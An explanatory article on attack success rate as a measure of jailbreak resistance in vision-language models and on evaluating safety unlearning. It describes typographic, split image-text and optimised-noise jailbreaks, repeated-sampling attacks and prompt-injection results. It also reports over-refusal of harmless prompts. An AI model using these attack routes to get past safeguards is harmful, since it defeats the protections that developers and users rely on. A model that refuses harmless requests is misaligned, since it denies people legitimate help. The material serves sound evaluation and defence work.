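# Attack success rate and the trade between safety and utility when vision-language models unlearn

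## Vision-language models, jailbreaks and unlearning

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can photograph a circuit board and ask which component has burnt out. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around the training, some of which use the image. Researchers usually measure how well a model resists by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. One proposed repair is machine unlearning, which is further training that makes a model stop producing a chosen kind of answer. Researchers who propose it mostly cite a fall in ASR as evidence that it worked, but ASR also falls when a model gets worse at answering anything.

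### The parts of the model

Most current VLMs combine an image encoder, a connecting module and a language model, a design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls prevalent. The encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent what the patches show. The connecting module, often a small neural network, then maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the language model's input as a single sequence, with the image vectors first and the vectors for the user's typed words after them. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

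Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, write the arrangement as a chain of functions. Slightly simplified, it is:

answer = L(text, P(V(image)))

V is the image encoder, P is the connecting module (called a projection) and L is the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in most of the unlearning experiments, L is Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) notes that some other VLMs instead feed in image features through extra attention layers.

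L produces every answer, so a change to L can in principle affect replies to both typed requests and pictures. But a typed word and a photograph of the thing it names reach L as different vectors, so training L to respond a certain way to the word may not change how it responds to the photograph.

### Why an image can get past safety training

One standard method of safety training is supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to give set refusals to harmful requests and normal answers to harmless ones. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards replies that people prefer. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, point out that developers typically run these methods on typed prompts and do no direct safety training on images.

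*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how often six models refused unsafe prompts presented as text alone and as text with an image. It used 972 paired samples from the MM-SafetyBench benchmark.

| Model | Refusals, text only (%) | Refusals, with image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7B) | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 |
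| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the image versions were just vaguer, so that the models missed the harmful intent. They had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the meaning of the two versions of each prompt, and for the unsafe prompts these models judged them equivalent in 97% and 98% of cases. When the four open models failed to refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers engaged with the harmful request at least in part. LLaVA-NeXT fully addressed the request in only a quarter of those answers, so a missing refusal is a warning sign but does not necessarily mean the answer was harmful.

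The common explanation for why images make such a difference is that safety training contained too few harmful image examples. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) partly accept this, but argue that it cannot fully explain why a model with solid refusals in text fails on a request with the same meaning in another form. Their own explanation concerns activations, the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes an input. They averaged the activations for harmful typed requests that a model refused, did the same for those it answered, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". They then paired typed requests with versions in other media and measured how far the change of medium displaced the activations, leaving out any movement along the refusal direction. They call this displacement drift.

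In all three models they examined, greater drift was associated with higher ASR and with more overlap between refused and answered requests along the refusal direction. More tellingly, ASR generally fell when they subtracted the drift while the model was running, even though the subtraction itself added nothing along the refusal direction at the layer where they applied it. Subtracting too much drift hurt performance on ordinary tasks.

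In the *MMAligner* experiments, Zhang and colleagues pushed the activations of harmless image inputs along a refusal direction derived from text. The four open models then refused 68% to 92% of these inputs, compared with at most 18% after a push of equal size backwards or sideways. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when the input includes an image, but harmful image requests mostly fail to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of unsafe typed requests exceeded the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 43% of unsafe image requests.

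The two accounts disagree about whether the boundary between refusing and answering stays reliable, but both attribute the failure to where image inputs land inside the language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) traces the problem further back, to a gap between image and text vectors that appears during pretraining and persists through later training. It also reports that models with a larger gap tend to answer harmful prompts more often, though this is a correlation. Because experiments on activations require access to a model's internals, the evidence on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash is limited to their refusal rates.

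Adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, kept the whole request in typed text and attached a blank canvas. On harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three open models showed no rise, and two others shifted in the opposite direction. In the models that did refuse more harmless prompts, the blank canvas also lowered ASR on harmful prompts by 5 to 18 points. These results are compatible with the *MMAligner* table, because the picture there carried part of the request's meaning. Since adding a picture does not always make a VLM easier to attack, an evaluator has to measure each model with and without the image.

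### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that the model's safety training should have prevented. For a harmless example, a café might train its VLM assistant never to give out the recipe for the house lemonade.

A text-based attack uses only words. For example, the customer might ask for a short story in which a retired barista recites the recipe to her granddaughter. In a vision-text attack, an image carries some or all of the request. The customer might upload a photograph of the lemonade and type, "How do I make what is in the picture?", without mentioning lemonade in the text. A typographic attack is a vision-text attack in which the request appears as writing inside the image, such as when the customer writes the whole request on a card and photographs it.

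Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which exploit the extra input channel, from attacks that add mathematically optimised noise to a picture. Their unlearning study addresses the first kind, and they leave open whether an unlearned model can withstand the noise.

The word "attack" is broader in these papers than the café example suggests. Evaluators routinely count a blunt harmful question, with no disguise whatever, as an attack too. ASR then comes from a simple division:

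ASR = harmful requests that got a harmful answer ÷ all harmful requests tried

If an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests and a judge (the rule, classifier or person that decides what counts as a success) marks 30 of the answers as harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. A lower ASR is safer. The calculation is more complicated when each request gets several attempts, but its basic form stays the same.

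### Unlearning with a forget set and a retain set

Machine unlearning began as a way to delete data. If someone withdraws consent for a photograph, for example, the developer wants a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on that photograph. Retraining from scratch without the photograph would achieve this, but it is often impractical for a large model. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), therefore defines the goal as a model statistically close to the one that retraining without the deleted data would have produced.

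Safety researchers adapted this method to stop models from giving harmful answers. The forget set holds harmful examples, usually requests paired with harmful answers, and the retain set holds harmless ones. Further training makes the model less likely to give the answers in the forget set while keeping its behaviour on the retain set steady. In one of their experiments, Balaji and colleagues used 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs as the forget set and 617 ordinary questions as the retain set, far fewer examples than are used to train a VLM initially.

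With this change of target, unlearning can no longer be judged by the survey's comparison with a retrained model. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built their forget set by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful questions about images and keeping its harmful replies. Those replies were never part of LLaVA's training data, so there is nothing to leave out when retraining. Researchers therefore have to judge unlearning by the model's behaviour, which is why the argument came to rely so heavily on ASR.

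Researchers also have to choose the form of the examples. Textual unlearning uses text-only forget and retain sets, while multimodal unlearning uses sets that pair images with text. Chakraborty and colleagues tried textual unlearning because all inputs end up in the language model, so training that component to steer away from harmful answers might also protect against image attacks, without the labour of collecting harmful image-text pairs. They trained only the language model and froze the image encoder and the connecting module. The two forms can also be combined. *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the image with a written description for some forget examples and keeps the image for the rest.

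### The model that refuses everything

Before unlearning, a hypothetical VLM gives harmful answers to 60 of 100 harmful requests and useful answers to 90 of 100 harmless ones. The developer then runs an unlearning procedure that goes badly wrong, and the model replies "I cannot help with that" to every input, even when asked what animal is in a photograph of a cat. Its ASR falls from 60% to zero, but its rate of useful answers to harmless requests also falls from 90% to zero, which ASR does not measure.

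The attack success rate excludes harmless requests, so it cannot show any damage unlearning does to the model's performance on them. Evaluators also need to measure utility, which is how well the model still does ordinary, harmless tasks.

Chen and colleagues applied the crudest unlearning method, gradient ascent, to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely and does nothing to protect its other abilities. ASR on the forget-set requests fell from 64.1% to 0.0%, and no method in their comparison did better. But the model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 64.4 to 15.3, and GPT-4o, which graded its replies to retain-set questions for correctness, helpfulness and relevance, gave it 0 out of 100. Its refusal rate on the harmful requests was also zero, which suggests degenerate output, meaning repetitive or incoherent text that neither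 refuses nor helps.

### Why the experiments use small open models

Unlearning changes a model's weights (its parameters), so researchers can only do it to models whose weights they can get and train. An outsider can measure the ASR of a commercial model through its public interface but cannot make the model unlearn anything. Chakraborty and colleagues say they chose two LLaVA models for this reason, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and that limited computing resources kept them from using larger ones. Later work has stayed near that size. Balaji and colleagues used two 7-billion-parameter models and one with 9 billion, Yao and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion, and *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) built its VLMs around 7-billion-parameter language models. Chen and colleagues went up to 13 billion.

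Results from LLaVA-1.5-7B may not generalize to other models, and its size is only part of the reason. The model was already weak at refusing harmful requests before any unlearning. In the *MMAligner* comparison, it refused fewer than half of the unsafe requests even in plain text, while Qwen2.5-VL, a model of about the same size, refused 82%. An unlearning method can therefore lower the attack success rate a great deal on LLaVA. It would have much less room to do so on a model that already refuses most harmful requests, and could still do just as much harm to that model's ordinary abilities.

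## What an attack success rate counts

When each request gets one answer, attack success rate (ASR) can simply be the number of harmful answers divided by the number of requests. Many evaluators sample several answers or run several attacks per request, so they also have to decide what counts as one success. Their definitions differ so much that two figures called ASR can measure different things. An evaluator therefore needs to choose a definition before running any tests.

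### The formula and its parts

The definition has four parts: a set of harmful requests, a number of attempts per request, a judge, and a rule that combines the attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version. With K attempts for every request, it is:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₖ J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ)

Here n is the number of requests, qᵢ is the i-th request and yᵢₖ is the model's response to it on attempt k. The judge J scores a response 1 if it counts as harmful and 0 otherwise. The max gives a request a score of 1 if any of its K responses scored 1. The result is the one-shot ASR when K is 1 and the best-of-K ASR when K is larger.

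The formula counts requests, so twenty harmful answers to the same request add no more than one does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, when the number is usually a share of the attacker's goals. An evaluator can therefore raise the rate by making it easier for a request to count, without improving any attack.

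Suppose an evaluator tries three attacks on four requests and takes one response each time.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | harmful | safe | safe |
| Request B | harmful | safe | safe |
| Request C | safe | harmful | safe |
| Request D | safe | safe | safe |

Three of the twelve responses are harmful, which is 25%. The best single attack gets a harmful answer to two of the four requests, which is 50%. At least one attack works on three of the four requests, which is 75%. Researchers have published all three kinds of figure as ASR, and their labels do not always make clear which kind they mean. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the best single attack and another used it for success by any attack.

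The gaps can be larger in practice. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 36 variants of bijection learning, an attack that puts requests into an invented code, on the open model Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, about five times the typical figure. That rate might be useful to someone choosing an attack. But for each request, at least one variant succeeded, so a developer facing attackers who can try all 36 should consider the success rate to be 100%.

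### The probability that the rate estimates

An evaluator who tries 200 requests usually wants to know how the model would handle other requests of the same kind. The measured rate is then an estimate of a probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should write that probability down first. They define it through a threat model with three components: an exact criterion for a harmful response, a distribution from which the requests come, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can change. The one-shot ASR estimates:

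α = P(the response to a randomly drawn request meets the criterion)

The best-of-K ASR estimates a different probability:

α_K = P(at least one of K responses to a randomly drawn request meets the criterion)

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make that comparison valid. Even when two probabilities are worth comparing, each attack success rate may measure its probability poorly if some requests are not really harmful or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

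A usable threat model for a VLM might let the attacker type text and upload one image, without seeing the weights, and get one response at the developer's recommended settings. The attack succeeds if the response gives usable help with the harmful request. The evaluator then runs the original and unlearned models under the same conditions to find out what unlearning did.

Changing one test condition can shift ASR by tens of percentage points. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and then with multi-turn conversations. GPT-5.4's ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Nova Lite's fell by almost 35 points, so evaluators cannot assume that a model's ASR in conversations will be at least as high as its single-prompt ASR.

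### What extra attempts do

Suppose one attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1−p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is:

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1−p)^K

This grows quickly even when p is small. For p = 0.01, Nguyen and colleagues calculate a rise from 1% with one attempt to about 60% with 90. The formula fits an attacker who repeatedly sends the same prompt to a model that samples its answers at random, but not an attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt. It is also of little use when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, is zero, because the model then gives nearly the same answer every time and p is close to 0 or 1.

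The best-of-K ASR depends on how p varies across requests. For example, two hypothetical models could both have a one-shot ASR of 5%. In model A, every request succeeds with probability 0.05, while in model B, 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request (K) | Model A: best-of-K ASR | Model B: best-of-K ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
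| 100 | 99% | 5% |

These two models are the extremes. If the attempts are independent, a model with a one-shot ASR of 5% has an expected best-of-20 ASR between 5% and 64%. Where it falls in that range depends on the spread of p, which the one-shot ASR doesn't measure.

This matters for unlearning. Suppose a model always answers 60% of harmful requests and always refuses the other 40%. Unlearning then cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 1 to 0.1 for each request in the first group. The one-shot ASR falls from 60% to 6%, but the best-of-20 ASR falls only from 60% to about 53%, because 1 − 0.9^20 is 0.88 and 60% of that is 0.53. Someone willing to press "regenerate" twenty times would still get harmful answers to almost as many requests as before. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same worry about safety training in general, that it may make harmful answers less likely on any one try without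 reliably preventing them.

Real curves tend to lie between the extremes. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every test case had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others, although attempts that tended to fail together would have a similar effect.

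An evaluator who keeps every response can calculate several of these rates afterwards. If 2 of the 20 logged responses to a request are harmful, the best-of-5 estimate for that request is 45%, the chance that 5 of the 20 picked at random include at least one harmful response. Averaging these estimates over all requests gives the best-of-5 ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their code. They warn that such problems are often impossible to correct later without very detailed logs.

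### Published rates that do not compare

Chouldechova and colleagues took one of their examples from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, a text-only model. The new method, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

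Huang and colleagues computed the two numbers differently. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 generation settings, such as different temperatures, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses to each request for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps on a string of text to add to the request, then sampled a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would, by the formula above, succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

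They also tested how much the generation settings mattered on their own. Using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and 100 harmful requests, they sampled 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. One-shot ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all of them and changed only at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. This happened because higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the success probability of others from practically zero to slightly above it. The average hardly changed, but many more requests could now succeed at least once in 49 attempts. In terms of the invented example, the higher temperature made the model less like B and more like A.

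In a second case, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods at roughly 50 attempts each. Their baseline, plain requests with no jailbreak, got a single attempt and scored 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts too, at a temperature of 2.0, the rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The judges were not identical, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak's success rate is evidence that the method adds something only if it is higher than the rate for plain requests with the same number of attempts.

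Repeated sampling also raises the ASR at temperatures below 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.8, the default in the popular software Ollama, and sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. The ASR was zero with one response per request. With 100, it was 50% when a larger language model graded the answers for refusal, detail and persuasiveness, and 100% by target-string ASR, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Some of the responses behind these results were incoherent or off the subject. Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to call a safe answer harmful, so best-of-K rates need a more accurate judge than one-shot rates do.

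The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested the Vicuna-7B model with one attack that rephrases requests and another that wraps them in fiction. When the rephrasing attack could collect up to 25 responses and the fiction attack got one, rephrasing had a success rate 32 percentage points higher. When both could collect at most five, its success rate was 50 points lower. The change also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators match the number of responses across attacks and report how failures accumulate with repeated attempts.

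Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these rates don't show how easily attacks succeed against current models. The problem with the comparisons comes from the method, and it would arise with any model that samples its answers.

### Sampling error

A rate measured on a small set of requests also has sampling error. For an ASR of 15% on 200 requests, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 11% to 21%.

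Unlearning papers often report rates at or near zero, where the uncertainty is easy to forget. Suppose none of 72 requests succeeds. If the true rate is p, this happens with probability (1−p)^72. That probability equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.041, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4%. If the true rate were any higher, the evaluator would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When no request succeeds, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so bringing it below 1% takes about 300 requests.

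The same calculation applies to developers' announcements. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser test scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the scenarios are treated as independent draws from a larger population, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. That is a good result, but a 2% rate would matter to a company whose agent opens thousands of web pages a day.

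Sampling more responses per request tells an evaluator more about those requests, but not about requests outside the set. Suppose an evaluator samples 20 responses to each of 72 requests and none of the 1,440 responses is harmful. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.2% only if the responses were independent, and responses to the same request tend to resemble each other. Near-duplicate requests cause the same problem, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench, a common benchmark, to avoid them.

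An evaluation that gives two models the same requests should compare their results request by request. If one unlearning method leaves 0 successful attacks out of 72 and another leaves 3, the methods differ on only three requests. If they were equally safe, all three differences would favor the same method a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), so 0% against 4% is very weak evidence that the first method is safer.

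None of these intervals accounts for error from a badly chosen set of requests or a faulty judge, and a larger sample narrows the intervals without correcting that error.

### How developers and benchmarks report it in 2026

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of a jailbreak test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The test puts 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first as written and then reworked by jailbreak attacks, eleven of which count towards the results. It uses only text, and every attack is limited to one turn. ASR is defined as harmful responses divided by all responses under attack. If one of eleven attacks works on a request, this method counts one success in eleven, while a best-of-K count would mark the whole request as a success.

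Alongside ASR, the study reports the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe responses to the plain prompts minus the share under attack. Across all models, harmful responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap isolates what the attacks added, which ASR alone does not. But an unsafe model can still have a small gap, because a model that answers half of all harmful requests, disguised or not, has a gap of zero. An evaluator of an unlearned model should therefore report both rates along with the gap.

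Maple and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their rates for each type of harm, and some of those rates rest on very few cases. The baseline for violent crime is 1.56%, or 3 of 192 responses (24 prompts given to each of eight models). Even if all 192 responses were independent, the Wilson interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%, but they are not independent because every model received the same prompts. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is the smallest sample in their benchmark and plan to enlarge it.

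Version 1.0 also leaves out images. Version 0.5 covered VLMs, using MLCommons's Multimodal Safety Test Suite to set the baseline. MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models tested for that version scored as well under attack as on ordinary safety prompts.

Developers measure attack success in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts and gives the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. The second uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This pass rate is one minus the best-of-n ASR, and OpenAI plots it against n. Both tests leave out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also warns that the fixed prompts were written to defeat its earlier models, so the comparison puts those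 models at a disadvantage. For requests that combine text and images, OpenAI reports the share of safe responses and doesn't mention repeated attempts in its description of the test.

Anthropic has published the fullest figures on repeated attempts, though they are for prompt injection. In a comparison of developers' safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. An earlier VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6 shows that success rates can vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts, which a single score does not capture. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks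 succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

The number of attempts also changes how large an improvement looks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate fell by 0.3 points at one attempt (from 0.5% to 0.2%) and by 3.5 points within 15 attempts (from 5.5% to 2.0%), though the relative reductions are about the same.

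### A measure without a particular attack

Every ASR depends on which attacks the evaluator ran. Li, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Retention Score*, propose a measure for VLMs that avoids this dependence. They use an image-generating model to make synthetic pairs of images and text, feed the pairs to the VLM, and have a classifier score how toxic each reply is. The measure is based on the margin in these toxicity scores. A wider margin means that a change to the input would have to do more to make the replies count as toxic. The score has two versions, Retention-I for changes to the image and Retention-T for changes to the text.

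Li and colleagues prove that the score can serve as a certificate of robustness, a guarantee that covers every change to the input within certain limits, including attacks no one has invented yet. An ASR can never provide this guarantee. Their method also takes less time than running attacks, and it ranked MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA consistently. Most of the VLMs they tested were less robust than the corresponding models without the visual component. For Google's Gemini, the score depended heavily on the safety setting.

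Toxicity is a property of the language in a reply, so a toxicity classifier may find nothing to flag in calm, courteous instructions for something dangerous. This is a serious gap when the measure is used to judge unlearning. Certificates of this kind also cover only limited changes to an input, and a typographic attack replaces the whole picture with a written request, a much bigger change than adding noise to a photograph. The result depends on the classifier and on how closely the synthetic pairs resemble what users send, and the score does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed. Like ASR, it also needs a separate test of utility, since a model that refuses everything produces no toxic text.

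## Choosing text and image-text attacks

A VLM may refuse a typed request but answer the same request when it is presented in an image, so a test set for an unlearned model needs both text-based and vision-text attacks. Most evaluators take these attacks from a small group of published collections. A low ASR means something different on each collection, and sometimes it has causes unrelated to safety.

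### Three kinds of vision-text attack

A typographic attack, like the café customer's photographed card, works only on a model that can read the text in the image and treats it as an instruction.

Other attacks split the request between image and text, as the customer did with the photograph of the lemonade. The model has to recognise the drink and connect it with the typed words to detect a request it should refuse.

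Optimised image noise alters a picture's pixel values but not its subject. The attacker adjusts the pixels step by step, keeping changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The request can stay in the typed text. This method requires access to a model's weights or many queries, so attackers often compute the noise on one model and use it on another. If the attack then fails, the noise may not have transferred to the second model.

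These attacks can rank models in opposite orders. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on six open VLMs. FigStep, a typographic attack, succeeded on 42% of requests against Qwen-VL and 6% against MiniGPT4-7B. ImgJP, which uses optimised noise, succeeded on 11% and 51% respectively. ImgJP had an advantage on MiniGPT4-7B because Weng and colleagues computed its noise on models from that family. Even so, an evaluator who ran only one of these two attacks would have thought one of the models fairly safe.

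### What the published sets contain

| Set | What one item contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A harmful request in typed text | About 450 per test (estimate) |
| FigStep | A harmful request written in an image, with a harmless typed instruction | 500 questions; 50 in the small version |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | A picture of something harmful, with a typed instruction that doesn't name it | About 144 (estimate) |
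| JailBreakV-28K | A typed jailbreak with an added image, or an image attack | 28,000 items from 2,000 requests |
| Mini JailBreakV | The same, in a small test subset | About 280 (estimate) |
| MM-SafetyBench | A typed question about a related picture, a written phrase or both | 5,040 pairs |
| VLGuard, unsafe part | An image and a query, with the harm in the text or in both | About 442 per test (estimate) |
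| SPA-VL, unsafe part | An image and a safety-related question | About 265 per test (estimate) |

The test sizes are estimates based on published rates, and the full collections can be much larger. An ASR is a whole number of successes divided by the number of items, so 75.69% fits 109 successes out of 144 but no whole number out of 100. The rates that Chakraborty and colleagues give for their two original models fit tests of 450, 144 and 280 items. The original models' rates in *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fit tests of 442 and 265 items.

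PKU-SafeRLHF comes from a project that collected human preferences between answers. A low ASR on it means that a model rarely gives harmful answers to plain typed requests, which is the easiest test here. Before any unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of only 16% on the test set, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. Testing text attacks properly also requires typed jailbreaks.

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict, then reviewed them all by hand. Across six open VLMs, the average ASR was 44.8% for the typed questions and 82.5% for the typographic versions. People judged the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. Because every image has the same layout, a low ASR shows resistance to that layout, not to written requests in general.

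Jailbreak in Pieces, by Shayegani and colleagues, is the main example of a split attack. One version shows the harmful word or object openly, and another uses optimised noise to make the model process a harmless-looking picture as the harmful one. Gong and colleagues tried the open version on 150 questions that MiniGPT4, with Llama 2 as its language model, had never answered when they were typed. It succeeded on 18% to 30%, depending on the topic, compared with 38% to 86% for FigStep. A low ASR on this set could mean that the model detects harm spread across two inputs, or that it fails to combine them.

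### Why JailBreakV-28K is mostly a text test

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *JailBreakV* from 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies. They wrote some, generated others with GPT and took the rest from existing collections. They used known jailbreak methods to turn these requests into 89,940 text prompts, tried the prompts on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. Each of these prompts appears four times, once each with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture, which makes 20,000 items. The other 8,000 items use FigStep and the methods of MM-SafetyBench.

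LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 60% to 63% on the typed jailbreaks, whichever image came with them, and 7% to 20% on the image attacks. Its overall ASR was 46.8%, and would have fallen only to about 44% if the model had resisted every image attack. An evaluator should therefore report the typed and image results separately, and count the 20,000 typed items as 5,000 prompts when estimating sampling error.

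Luo and colleagues conclude that text-based attacks are more effective than image-based ones. However, they had selected the text prompts for their success on models including Vicuna-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, and they describe no such filter for the image attacks. Their result shows that jailbreaks that work on language models carry over well to VLMs, but it doesn't show whether VLMs are more vulnerable to text or to images.

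### MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard, SPA-VL and newer sets

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) grew out of an experiment that paired harmful questions with either a related picture from an image search or an unrelated one. ASR was much higher with the related pictures. The benchmark covers 13 scenarios, and each of its related images contains a generated picture, a written phrase, or both. Luo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of about 7% with either the picture or the phrase alone and 20% with both. Testing only one type of image could therefore miss most of the attacks that succeed.

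VLGuard and SPA-VL are used for both safety training and testing. VLGuard pairs unsafe queries with refusals and safe ones with normal answers, while SPA-VL gives a preferred and a rejected answer for each question. Chen and colleagues found that more than 80% of VLGuard's safe queries begin with "what", while only unsafe ones begin with "share". A model can therefore do well on VLGuard's test partly by reacting to the first word. After supervised safety fine-tuning (SFT) on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an ASR of 0.23% on the unsafe test queries, but 55% when Chen and colleagues tried three rewordings of each query with a "safe" opening word. On SPA-VL, which the model had not trained on, its ASR was 14% even without rewording. A low ASR on the dataset a model was trained on is weak evidence that it is safe elsewhere.

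These older sets remain in use. *Safety Mirage* tests on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard and SPA-VL, the 2026 *MMAligner* comparison took its prompts from MM-SafetyBench, and *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) draws on JailBreakV-28K. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on the newer *MME-Safety*, which labels each item by risk scenario, severity and how well the text and the image each hide the harm. These labels could help show whether unlearning lowers ASR only where the harm is obvious. *SafeBench* (2024), also multimodal, addresses weaknesses in the quality of earlier queries and in how answers are scored. Gong and colleagues also call their 500 FigStep questions "SafeBench", so evaluators need to specify which set they used.

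Two success rates for the same attack are not necessarily comparable either. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FigStep's ASR was 84% in Gong and colleagues' test and 8% in Luo and colleagues'. Weng and colleagues got 84% with GPT-4 as the judge and 50.5% with a classifier. The tests used different questions and judges, and Gong and colleagues allowed five attempts.

### Requests that are not really harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 prompts used in the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods described earlier. Each prompt was supposed to ask for something that a provider's policy forbids. They judged that answering the ten prompts on "political activities" would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and would not break it in two. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps.

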